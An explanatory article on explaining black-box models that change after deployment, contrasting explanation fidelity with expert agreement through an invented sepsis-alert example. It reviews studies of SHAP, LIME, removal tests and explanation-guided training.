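# Measuring whether explanations of a changing black-box model still match expert judgement

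## Explanations of models that change after deployment

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal reasoning they cannot read directly. Deep neural networks are the standard example. A diagnostic network may have millions of numerical weights, and a doctor who inspected them all would still not know why it flagged one patient and not another. Hospitals and banks use such models anyway, so researchers have developed methods that generate explanations, which are short accounts of what drove a given output. An expert can read an explanation and judge whether the output was based on the right factors.

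Experts' judgement of an explanation can go out of date as hospitals retrain their models, patient populations change, and medical opinion shifts. By June, an explanation that experts endorsed in January may describe a model that is no longer in use. Or a new explanation may describe the June model accurately but not match what experts think should drive the decision.

In this invented example, a hospital runs a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk is high. All figures for the hospital are also invented.

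### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each input feature's influence on one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a widely used attribution method. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

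Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set $S$. With $n$ features in the full set $F$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

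Suppose the sepsis model has two inputs, heart rate and lactate (a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection). The average predicted risk is 8%. For one patient, lactate alone raises the expected risk to 30%, heart rate alone raises it to 16%, and the two together give the model's prediction of 44%. If lactate is added first, it contributes 22 points and heart rate then contributes 14. If heart rate is added first, it contributes 8 points and lactate then contributes 28. Averaging the two orders gives 25 points to lactate and 11 to heart rate, and 8 + 25 + 11 = 44.

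Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution method has three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and the scores are consistent between models. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in the new model as in the old, whatever the other inputs, its score must not fall. This is useful for comparing versions, but it applies only to exact scores computed with the same reference data, which can change. For a linear model with independent features, the score is $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If each unit of lactate adds 8 points and a patient's lactate is 4, the score falls from 20 to 16 when the average patient's lactate rises from 1.5 to 2, even though neither the model nor the patient has changed.

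A surrogate model explains a black box by imitating it. LIME, the best-known local version, generates variations on one input, such as a patient's record, and runs the black box on them. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the variations nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. This model approximates the black box around one patient and may be badly wrong about another.

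A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to differ. For example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant on £45,000. Such statements may no longer hold when the model changes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, treats continued validity under a changed classifier as a property that methods must be designed to secure. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that advice that holds under one model may fail under its replacement. The loan applicant who returns earning £45,000 may be refused again because the new model has different criteria.

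Language models can also write explanations of their own output, such as a note to the nurse that rising lactate prompted the alert. These explanations read the most like a colleague's, but the model generates them the same way as any other text, so the wording alone does not establish what caused the alert.

### What can change

Two distributions describe a model's environment: $P(x)$, how often each kind of input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$, how often outcome $y$ follows input $x$.

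**Inputs.** Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. If the illustrative hospital opens a ward for the elderly, its average patient becomes older, but the risk at any given age and set of readings stays the same. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of explanation methods used in building and running machine-learning systems, cites a real case from emergency admissions during COVID-19. Researchers used explanations to detect that the incoming patients were changing and to characterise how.

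Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$. For example, if emergency staff at the hospital start giving antibiotics to everyone who arrives with high lactate, the same reading will precede sepsis less often. The unchanged model still adds 25 points for high lactate. An accurate explanation will report those 25 points, because the error is in the model.

Teams usually respond to drift by updating the model, so drift and model changes tend to occur together. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes three updating regimes. Under conventional updating, a team fixes problems found by users or occasional audits. Dynamic updating adds constant performance monitoring but keeps updates as separate events. Continuous updating routinely feeds new data back into the model. Even reordering the training data can produce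 a substantially different model. At the hospital, retraining on last year's records makes heart rate the main driver of alerts instead of lactate.

Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so software usually estimates them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including weighted regression, sampling, and shortcuts for particular model types. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that rerunning the same modelling-and-explanation workflow on the same case with different random seeds can produce different explanations. If the hospital's software team switches to a faster estimator, the SHAP scores on the nurses' screens may change even though the model has not.

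Expert judgement can change as well as the model. Clinical guidelines change as research comes in, and sepsis is an awkward case because, as Hatherley notes, medicine has no universally accepted definition or diagnostic test for it. The hospital's sepsis committee might decide that heart rate deserves more weight than a single lactate reading. An explanation that was good by the old standard would then be a poor one, even though nothing technical in the system had changed.

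### Update opacity

Model updates have received more philosophical attention than these other changes. Hatherley uses "update opacity" to mean the difficulty of knowing how or why an update has changed a model's reasoning or behaviour. His formal definition is narrower and covers only cases where experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version gives output $y$ for the same input that an earlier version mapped to $z$.

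Hatherley's central example is a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, since an update can improve a model overall but make it worse on some cases. An ordinary explanation does not show which diagnosis is better, because it covers only the version now running. Updates can also disrupt the doctor's sense of when to rely on the system, which people learn by experience. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates disrupted what users had learned, and the joint performance of human and machine fell until users relearned it.

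Hatherley partly accepts the objection that human experts and clinical guidelines also change without explanation. He gives the example of unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which confused doctors and reduced their trust. But he replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why the advice has changed, and that a single colleague affects far fewer decisions than a model.

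He considers three remedies aimed at the problem directly.

- *Bi-factual explanations* answer the question of why the old version gave one output and the new version another, where both outputs really occurred. Hatherley expects them to inherit the weakness of after-the-fact explanation in general: they approximate the change in reasoning, and may lend false confidence.
- *Update cards* tell users after each update what has changed in performance, training data and known limits. They become impractical when updates come every other day, and they describe the model in general, which helps little with the patient in the bed.
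- *Compatibility scores* measure how many of the old model's correct answers survive. If the old sepsis model was right on 800 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right on 760 of those 800, the score is 0.95. Demanding a high score tends to limit how much an update can improve the model, and the score requires known right answers, which sepsis does not reliably supply.

He suggests that, until something better exists, simpler models that people can read directly may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings. Whether this reduces accuracy is disputed.

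*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) is a later, rough technical counterpart to the bi-factual idea. It subtracts the old model's attributions from the new model's for the same input: $\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x)$. Hemmat and Fatemi tried this on 45 pairs of classical models across three small standard datasets. Some superficial changes to settings left the ten top-ranked features identical, while changes to a model's basic structure could shift a lot of attribution between features. From the subtraction, a doctor can see which features gained or lost influence, but not why, or whether the change was for the better.

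### How people react when explanations change

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested whether crowd workers notice or care about such shifts. Each participant made 30 yes-or-no judgements with help from a model, which showed its prediction and the two features that supported it most, as measured by SHAP scores. After 15 judgements, the experimenters announced an update. From then on, participants in three groups saw explanations with high, medium or low similarity to those the old model would have given. The predictions were identical in all three groups, which isolates the effect of the explanations.

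One experiment involved predicting whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few participants had prior knowledge of. The other two involved predicting whether borrowers would default. A pilot survey of 184 workers had identified which loan features people consider relevant (income, credit score, loan amount) and irrelevant (such as the month of issue). In one loan experiment, the update replaced irrelevant features with relevant ones, and in the other it did the reverse.

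Wang and Yin measured trust and satisfaction on seven-point scales before and after the update. They measured reliance, which they call objective trust, as the share of tasks on which the participant's final answer matched the model's. The table compares the low-similarity group with the high-similarity group, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mushrooms | Loans: features become relevant | Loans: features become irrelevant |
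|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Change in stated trust | no reliable effect | +0.266 (−0.004 to 0.530) | −0.203 (−0.412 to 0.015) |
| Change in satisfaction | no reliable effect | +0.378 (0.124 to 0.631) | −0.385 (−0.598 to −0.169) |
| Change in reliance | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

The satisfaction results are clear. The trust results are weaker because both intervals just include zero, but they are stronger among participants who had correctly learned the old model's patterns (+0.523 and −0.521; both intervals exclude zero). The reliance row matters most for safety. When the explanations switched to features that people regard as irrelevant, participants liked the model less but followed it about as often as before. A further analysis of those who had learned the patterns found that the more they thought the explanations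 had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be, although nobody had received feedback on accuracy.

These experiments also show that the compatibility score can miss changes in explanations. The old and new models gave the same answers on the tasks participants saw after the update, so compatibility on those tasks was perfect, but in the low-similarity groups the models' explanations had almost no features in common.

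Wang and Yin warn against generalizing their results to experts or to life-and-death decisions. They used logistic regression models, two-feature explanations and deliberately obvious changes. Later studies examined related questions with different designs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) involved educators, who are closer to expert users. They trusted models less as the differences between explanations grew, but their trust in human teaching assistants held steady across the same scenarios. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther, unlike Wang and Yin, neither announced model changes nor showed explanations. Their 252 participants used a face-recognition search and judged whether the underlying model had changed from one trial to the next. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, even though one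 model was far more accurate than the other.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways to help people judge updates to a software agent. Participants corrected the agent in a simple grid game, then compared its old and new behaviour side by side. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched both versions in the situation where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly between them 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who watched them in the situation they had just corrected. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw. Finding the situation where scores differ most requires an agreed score, which is available in a game but may not be on a sepsis ward.

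### Three quantities, each with a date

User reactions are therefore a poor way to detect model changes. Users do not notice silent updates, and they may rely on the model just as much even after an announced and visible change in its reasoning. The alternative is to directly compare the model, its explanation, and the expert reference, which is the set of recorded expert judgements used to score explanations. Each needs a date, and the explanation also needs a note of the method and background data used to produce it. The record for the illustrative patient, whose predicted risk stays at 44% throughout, might look like this.

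| | Model | Explanation (SHAP points) | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | version 1 | lactate 25, heart rate 11 | lactate matters most (January) |
| June | version 2 | lactate 9, heart rate 27 | lactate matters most (January) |
| November | version 2 | lactate 9, heart rate 27 | heart rate matters most (November) |

The explanation matches the experts in January, fails to match them in June, and matches again in November, although nobody has changed the model since June. One patient cannot show a trend, and detecting a real lapse takes many cases and a tolerance set in advance. But even this one case shows that expert agreement differs from fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. If the screen in June still displayed the explanation from January, that explanation would agree perfectly with the experts but describe a model the hospital had already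 replaced.

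## Agreement with the model and agreement with the expert

Fidelity is a measure $F(e, f, x)$ that compares $e$, the explanation of one prediction, with $f$, the model that made the prediction from the patient's record $x$. Expert agreement is a measure $A(e, r)$ that compares the same explanation with $r$, the judgement that experts recorded about that patient. Researchers have proposed many formulas for each, but neither implies the other, because the two measures take different inputs. The January explanation would keep its perfect agreement score on the June screen, since $A$ does not depend on $f$. Fidelity also stays the same when a committee changes its mind about sepsis, because $r$ is not an input to $F$.

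In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations. They divide fidelity into correctness, meaning that the explanation reports what drives the model's output, and completeness, meaning that it covers all of the model's reasoning. An explanation can therefore be correct but incomplete, for instance if it accurately names lactate as a factor but omits a larger one. They call expert agreement plausibility, which they define as alignment with human expectations.

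### Four combinations at the hospital

Suppose the illustrative sepsis model has a third input, a code for the site that admitted the patient. The hospital has a main building and a smaller site, which admits one patient in seven and takes transfers of people with suspected infections. The smaller site's code is therefore correlated with sepsis in the hospital's records, although the site does not cause sepsis. The sepsis committee has recorded that lactate should matter most, heart rate next, and the site code not at all.

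Two versions of the model give the same patient at the smaller site a risk of 44%, compared with an average of 8%. The clinical version adds 25 points for lactate, 11 for heart rate and none for the code. The site version adds 24 points for the code, 8 for lactate and 4 for heart rate.

| | Screen shows lactate 25, heart rate 11, code 0 | Screen shows code 24, lactate 8, heart rate 4 |
|---|---|---|
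| Clinical version is running | Faithful, and experts endorse it. The hospital rightly keeps the model. | Unfaithful, and experts reject it. They blame a sound model for a fault in the explanation software. |
| Site version is running | Unfaithful, and experts endorse it. The hospital keeps a model that relies on the building. | Faithful, and experts reject it. They have found a real defect. |

Experts know whether they agree with an explanation, but they can't see whether it is faithful to the model. An explanation they endorse could be unfaithful because the screen showing it is outdated, and one they reject could be unfaithful because the software mixed up two columns of data. *Unifying VXAI* similarly notes that a strange image heatmap may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method, and that looking at the heatmap does not settle which.

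The defect in the site version matters for patients. If the model is linear, admission to the smaller site adds 28 points compared with admission to the main building. A patient in the main building with identical readings gets −4 points for the code instead of 24, and a predicted risk of 16%. If alerts start at 30%, nurses there receive no alert for someone who is just as ill. The explanation accurately showed how the model used the code, and the experts were right to object to that use. A hospital that judged explanation methods by expert agreement alone would have given this one a low score, even though the fault was in the model.

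### From a good explanation to a good model

It is tempting to reason as follows.

1. Experts endorse the explanation of the alert.
2. These experts know what should drive a sepsis alert.
3. Therefore the model reasons well about sepsis.

The two premises establish only that the explanation cites good reasons. The conclusion requires a third premise, that the explanation describes the model now running. When the site version is running but the screen still explains an older one, the first two premises are true and the conclusion is false. Even with the third premise, the argument covers only one alert, and a conclusion about the model in general needs many. The opposite argument, that the model is bad because experts reject the explanation, lacks the same premise.

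Experts cannot tell whether an explanation describes the model by studying the explanation more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who understood a model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility. They advise evaluators to use neither human judgement nor human-labelled correct answers in fidelity tests, because a fidelity test has to work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

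They call it dangerous to conflate the two qualities. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Better decisions by users do not prove fidelity either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the content-word highlights more and perform better, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its output.

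Faithfulness, the missing premise, is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of case. Researchers still have no agreed answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders, so anyone who calls an explanation faithful has to name the criterion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

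### Scores computed without the model

The most common type of metric in *Unifying VXAI*, with 119 references, compares an explanation with a reference answer. Some of these answers come from synthetic data, where researchers know the right answer because they built it in. Others are human annotations, and comparing an explanation with them tends to measure plausibility.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call such comparisons alignment metrics and object that the prior knowledge behind them is independent of the model. They demonstrated the problem with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights give each pixel's exact contribution. Its explanations scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the digit. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on the top-left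 pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every digit's score. This raised all the digits' scores by the same amount, so the classifications did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell to 0%, even though the explanations were exact both times.

The corner pixel does nothing to distinguish a 7 from a 1, so one can fairly object that an answer to why the classifier chose 7 should leave it out. But the Pointing Game would also have given 0% if the corner pixel had decided every classification and the explanation had correctly reported it. Conversely, Wang and Wang note that an edge detector would score highly, even though it traces outlines without any reference to the model.

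*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied fidelity tests to the words that people had marked as reasons in six text datasets. These human reasons did not consistently score well, and their scores varied greatly from model to model. Even when people give good reasons for a conclusion, a particular model may have used different ones.

### Using experts to find spurious features

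Wang and Wang still see a use for expert knowledge. When a faithful explanation conflicts with prior knowledge, they attribute the mismatch to the model, and they think the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches. Once the hospital has established fidelity by other means, it can rule out both unfaithful cells of the table and attribute an expert's rejection to the model.

Expert knowledge is necessary at that stage, because faithful explanations do not separate good reasons from bad ones. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations accurately showed that the networks relied on laterality markers, the labels that mark left and right on the film, but they showed this in the same form as reliance on cloudy areas of lung. A reader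 needs some knowledge of radiology to see that only the cloudy areas are a sign of disease.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people catch such features. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients in a training set, then trained networks to classify bone age. To check that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays the network had placed in other categories and counted how often the answer changed to pre-puberty. They classed a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if less than 10%. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and ran similar tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

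Attribution maps revealed the tag when the tester already knew about it and chose X-rays that contained it. The maps did worse with the blur. When the tester did not know the signal and had only images without it, no method conclusively revealed that the network relied on it. Some attribution maps also falsely indicated reliance on a signal that the network ignored.

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy. Participants who were not warned about spurious signals could not detect the problem with any of the three explanation methods. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has specified in advance. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*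 (2020), also found that attribution maps could identify a spurious background, but people reading them might still not make reliable decisions.

The hospital has one advantage over these participants: its features have names, so a committee member will probably notice a line reading "admitting site: 24". But the committee has to look at the right patients. In the main building the code contributes only −4 points, so the committee might not comment on it if the sampled cases all came from there. The advantage would also disappear if the same information entered through a feature that looked unremarkable, such as lactate readings that the smaller site's laboratory rounded differently.

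### Whether users need the truth about the algorithm

Another defence of plausibility is that people need it to make sense of an explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) therefore treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility. It also cites the view that an approximate explanation can give a particular user enough understanding for a particular task.

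For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff never asked how an algorithm worked. They wanted concrete examples, plain language, and explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague. Meske and colleagues propose systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense, to complement methods that explain how the model arrived at it.

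These interviews are weak evidence against requiring fidelity. The sample is small, and much of what the staff requested was help with documentation or videos on tasks such as applying a bandage, where there was no model decision to explain. Staff who do not want algorithmic detail may also still object to a false account. Meske and colleagues themselves distinguish between leaving out detail and giving a false account. When an explanation concerns a model's decision, they accept the omission of secondary factors but treat any claim about reasons the model did not have as misrepresentation. They hold that plausibility cannot replace fidelity, factual truth or consistency with professional knowledge. They also do not require plausibility, because an explanation that challenges someone's beliefs may seem implausible at first.

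The faithful explanation of the site version is an example. A nurse does not need the figure of 24 points, but "this alert mainly reflects which site admitted the patient" is short, plain and true. Requiring explanations to be plausible could suppress it.

Those who want meaningful explanations are right that fidelity is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual definition, because the classifier received nothing else. Yet the first component could choose the class itself and signal it with a code, such as selecting commas for one class and full stops for another. Someone reading the selected text would then learn nothing useful. Jacovi and Goldberg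 still reject plausibility as a goal. They see an ethical problem in building a system to persuade people who read its explanations to understand a decision.

### When experts have missed a real pattern

So far the committee has been right about what matters. Suppose a third version of the sepsis model gives 20 of its 36 points to a slow overnight fall in blood sodium, which the committee considers irrelevant, and fidelity tests confirm the explanation. Suppose also, for illustration, that this fall is a real early sign of sepsis that nobody has yet described. Agreement is low, as it was for the site code, but this time the expert reference is wrong. Retraining the model to ignore sodium would raise agreement but make the model worse.

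No calculation on $e$ and $r$ can distinguish these two situations, so the evidence has to come from patients. An obvious test is whether the pattern holds at other hospitals. Sodium would pass this test, but the site code would fail because it refers to a local building.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* reports, however, that part of the patients' positioning in the chest X-ray study kept a consistent relationship with the diagnosis across both datasets. A model that relied on positioning instead of disease could pass every external validation, because external validation exposes a feature only if its relationship with the outcome varies between populations. Sodium could have a similarly consistent relationship with the outcome if nurses everywhere gave extra fluids, which can dilute sodium, to patients they were already worried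 about. The model would then be detecting the nurses' suspicion and would add little for patients who had not worried anyone. The hospital could check for this by comparing patients who had received the same fluids.

Adebayo and colleagues hold that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. In this case, the experts themselves have a gap in their knowledge. The committee should therefore treat its disagreement as a reason to investigate, and record why it objects. "This is a building code" is a much stronger objection than "we know of no mechanism". If the investigation supports sodium, the committee can revise the reference, and agreement will rise without any change to the model.

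### Rewarding agreement during an update

A hospital with a low agreement score may be tempted to fix it in the next round of training. Explanation-guided learning does this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(X), Y\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong predictions. $L_{\text{exp}}$ penalises differences between the explanation that method $\xi$ produces and the experts' version $\tilde{E}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The second penalty is meant to make the model start using the experts' features.

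Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example of what can happen instead. A review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A system trained to imitate human-marked reasons classifies the review as negative because "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data. But it highlights "disappointed" because a person would have marked that word, so the explanation looks reasonable even though the classification still depends on "Iran".

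In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured how far a network's explanations can diverge from its behaviour. They trained networks to identify items of clothing placed on photographic backgrounds. The training images contained a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. In the main test images the shortcuts appeared at random, so a network that relied on them lost accuracy. The outline of the clothing served as the expert reference.

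Two of the training methods targeted the explanation directly, one by penalising attribution outside the clothing and the other by matching the attribution map to the clothing's outline. They raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The explanations improved most under gradient-based explanation methods, the family used in training, and less consistently under LIME and SHAP. Training on images showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the explanations less. It worked best against the square and the backgrounds, which masking can remove, and less well against the tint.

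Fidelity did not reliably follow either result. In one setting with the coloured square, a combination of methods improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the explanations towards the clothing, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the explanations changed more than the model's behaviour did. Explanations of an unguided network could score well on fidelity because they pointed to the square that the network used.

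The paper links its findings to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The images were synthetic, and other kinds of guidance may work better. The paper acknowledges that training on explanations can help when the reference reflects the real causes of the outcome.

The site code shows one way an explanation can improve while the model's reasoning stays the same. Gradient-based attribution measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly, but the code is always 0 for the main building or 1 for the smaller site. A network could learn a response that is flat around 0, flat around 1, and 28 points higher at 1. Its gradient for the code would be zero for every real patient, so the explanation would show no reliance on the site and the committee would approve it. The hospital could have the same problem without any special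 training if it built a dozen candidate updates and deployed the one with the highest agreement score. Its software team could expose the dependence by changing the code from 1 to 0 in a copy of the patient's record, which would lower the predicted risk from 44% to 16%.

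## Testing whether an explanation describes the current model

Most fidelity tests change an input and rerun the model, as when the site code is changed from 1 to 0. They check whether the model responds as the explanation implies it will. If lactate drove an alert, for instance, hiding the patient's lactate reading should lower the predicted risk. Software can run this test on thousands of patients without asking an expert, and can repeat it after every update.

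### Removing the top features

A removal test replaces the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, then measures how far the model's output falls. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for input $x$, and $x^{\setminus S_k}$ is the same input with the top $k$ features replaced, the result is

$$\Delta_k = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})$$

A large fall supports the explanation. But some models respond strongly to any change, so the test needs a control that applies the same replacement to $k$ random features.

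Suppose the hospital is running the site version of the illustrative sepsis model, and this version is linear. For the patient at the smaller site, it adds 24 points for the site code, 8 for lactate and 4 for heart rate. Replacing a feature's value with its hospital-wide average removes that feature's points. The software team tests two explanations of this patient's prediction. The fresh one ranks the site code first and lactate second. The stale one, which dates from the clinical version, ranks lactate first and heart rate second.

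| | Fall in risk, top feature replaced | Fall in risk, top two replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh explanation | 24 points | 32 points |
| Stale explanation | 8 points | 12 points |
| Random features (average of all choices) | 12 points | 24 points |

The fresh explanation scores higher than the control, and the stale one scores lower. Without the control, the stale explanation's 8 points might have looked like evidence in its favour, since this model does use lactate a little. The fresh explanation's score is twice the control's when $k = 1$, but only a third higher when $k = 2$, because two of the three possible pairs include the site code. At $k = 3$ every explanation would score the same. The test is therefore most informative when $k$ is small compared with the number of features. In practice the team would average the results over many patients.

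### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Researchers who work with text usually run the removal test in two directions. For a set $R$ of features that an explanation picks out,

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps the features in $R$ and removes everything else. Comprehensiveness (COMP) is the removal test again, and a high value is good. Sufficiency (SUFF) measures how much of the score disappears when the model sees only $R$, so a low value is good. To avoid relying on one choice of $k$, researchers often average over several, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

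Both tests use only the explanation's choice of features. Infidelity also uses the size of each attribution:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. A lower value is better, and zero means the attributions predicted every tested change exactly.

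The result depends heavily on which perturbations the tester chooses. The first illustrative patient had exact SHAP scores of 25 points for lactate and 11 for heart rate. Hiding lactate alone lowers the risk from 44% to 16%, a fall of 28 points. Hiding heart rate alone lowers it to 30%, a fall of 14 points. If the tester hides one feature at a time, the SHAP scores have an infidelity of $\frac{1}{2}(3^2 + 3^2) = 9$. Scores of 28 and 14 would have an infidelity of zero, even though they add up to 42 points and the prediction is only 36 points above average. The scores differ because 6 points of risk appear only when both readings are known. SHAP splits those points equally between the two readings, whereas hiding either reading removes all 6.

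*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an artificial case in which each of the three tests ranks a different explanation first. The model has four features and a score of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Removing the third and fourth together lowers it by 19, because the model requires at least one of them.

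| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency of top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

All three tests work as designed here, but each checks a different claim. One checks whether the attributions predict the effect of small changes, another whether the chosen features are enough for the prediction, and the third whether the prediction depends on those features. The paper recommends working out which claim an explanation makes in its setting and choosing the test accordingly.

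Its example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, listing the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's score for default risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. A Shapley split gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

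That favours ranking reasons by the effect of removing them one at a time, but this fails in the opposite situation, where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Removing just one then changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The paper leaves the choice of test open. A hospital tracking a model across versions should at least keep the same test, because switching could reverse the order of two explanations even if the model had not changed.

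### Matching a surrogate to the model

A surrogate such as LIME's makes a claim that is simpler to test: that its outputs match those of the black box. The tester runs the surrogate $g$ and the black box $f$ on the same $n$ inputs and counts how often they agree:

$$\text{Match}(g, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\bigr]$$

For risk scores, the equivalent measure is the average squared difference between the surrogate's scores and the model's. The surrogate is compared with the model's outputs, including its mistakes, so it scores worse when it is right about a patient the model got wrong.

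A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists two refinements. A local surrogate should match the model on cases close to the input it explains, and these cases can be real or synthetic. When one class is rare, testers can score each class separately. If the sepsis model alerts on 50 of 1,000 patients, a surrogate that never alerts agrees with it 95% of the time but scores zero on the alerts.

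A surrogate can become less accurate even if the model stays the same, because the model may be applied to data unlike the data the surrogate was fitted to. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reports the fidelity of LIME and SHAP explanations on training data and on shifted data from bail, academic and health records. With gradient-boosted trees as the black box, fidelity was about 14% to 17% lower on the shifted data. On the health records, LIME's fidelity fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

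Matching outputs is also weak evidence that a surrogate relies on the same inputs as the black box. If most patients at the smaller site had high lactate, a surrogate that used only lactate could reproduce most of the outputs of a black box that used only the site code. Removal tests on the black box would show which of the two inputs it used.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Removal tests can mislead because they can create inputs unlike any in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. For example, replacing the site code with its average gives a value of one seventh, but every real patient has a code of 0 or 1. A linear model still gives a sensible answer at one seventh. But the network described earlier, whose response was flat around 0 and around 1, had no training data in between, so its output there could be almost anything. A large fall might then reflect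 the impossible record more than the importance of the site. Blacking out patches of photographs or removing words from sentences raises the same problem.

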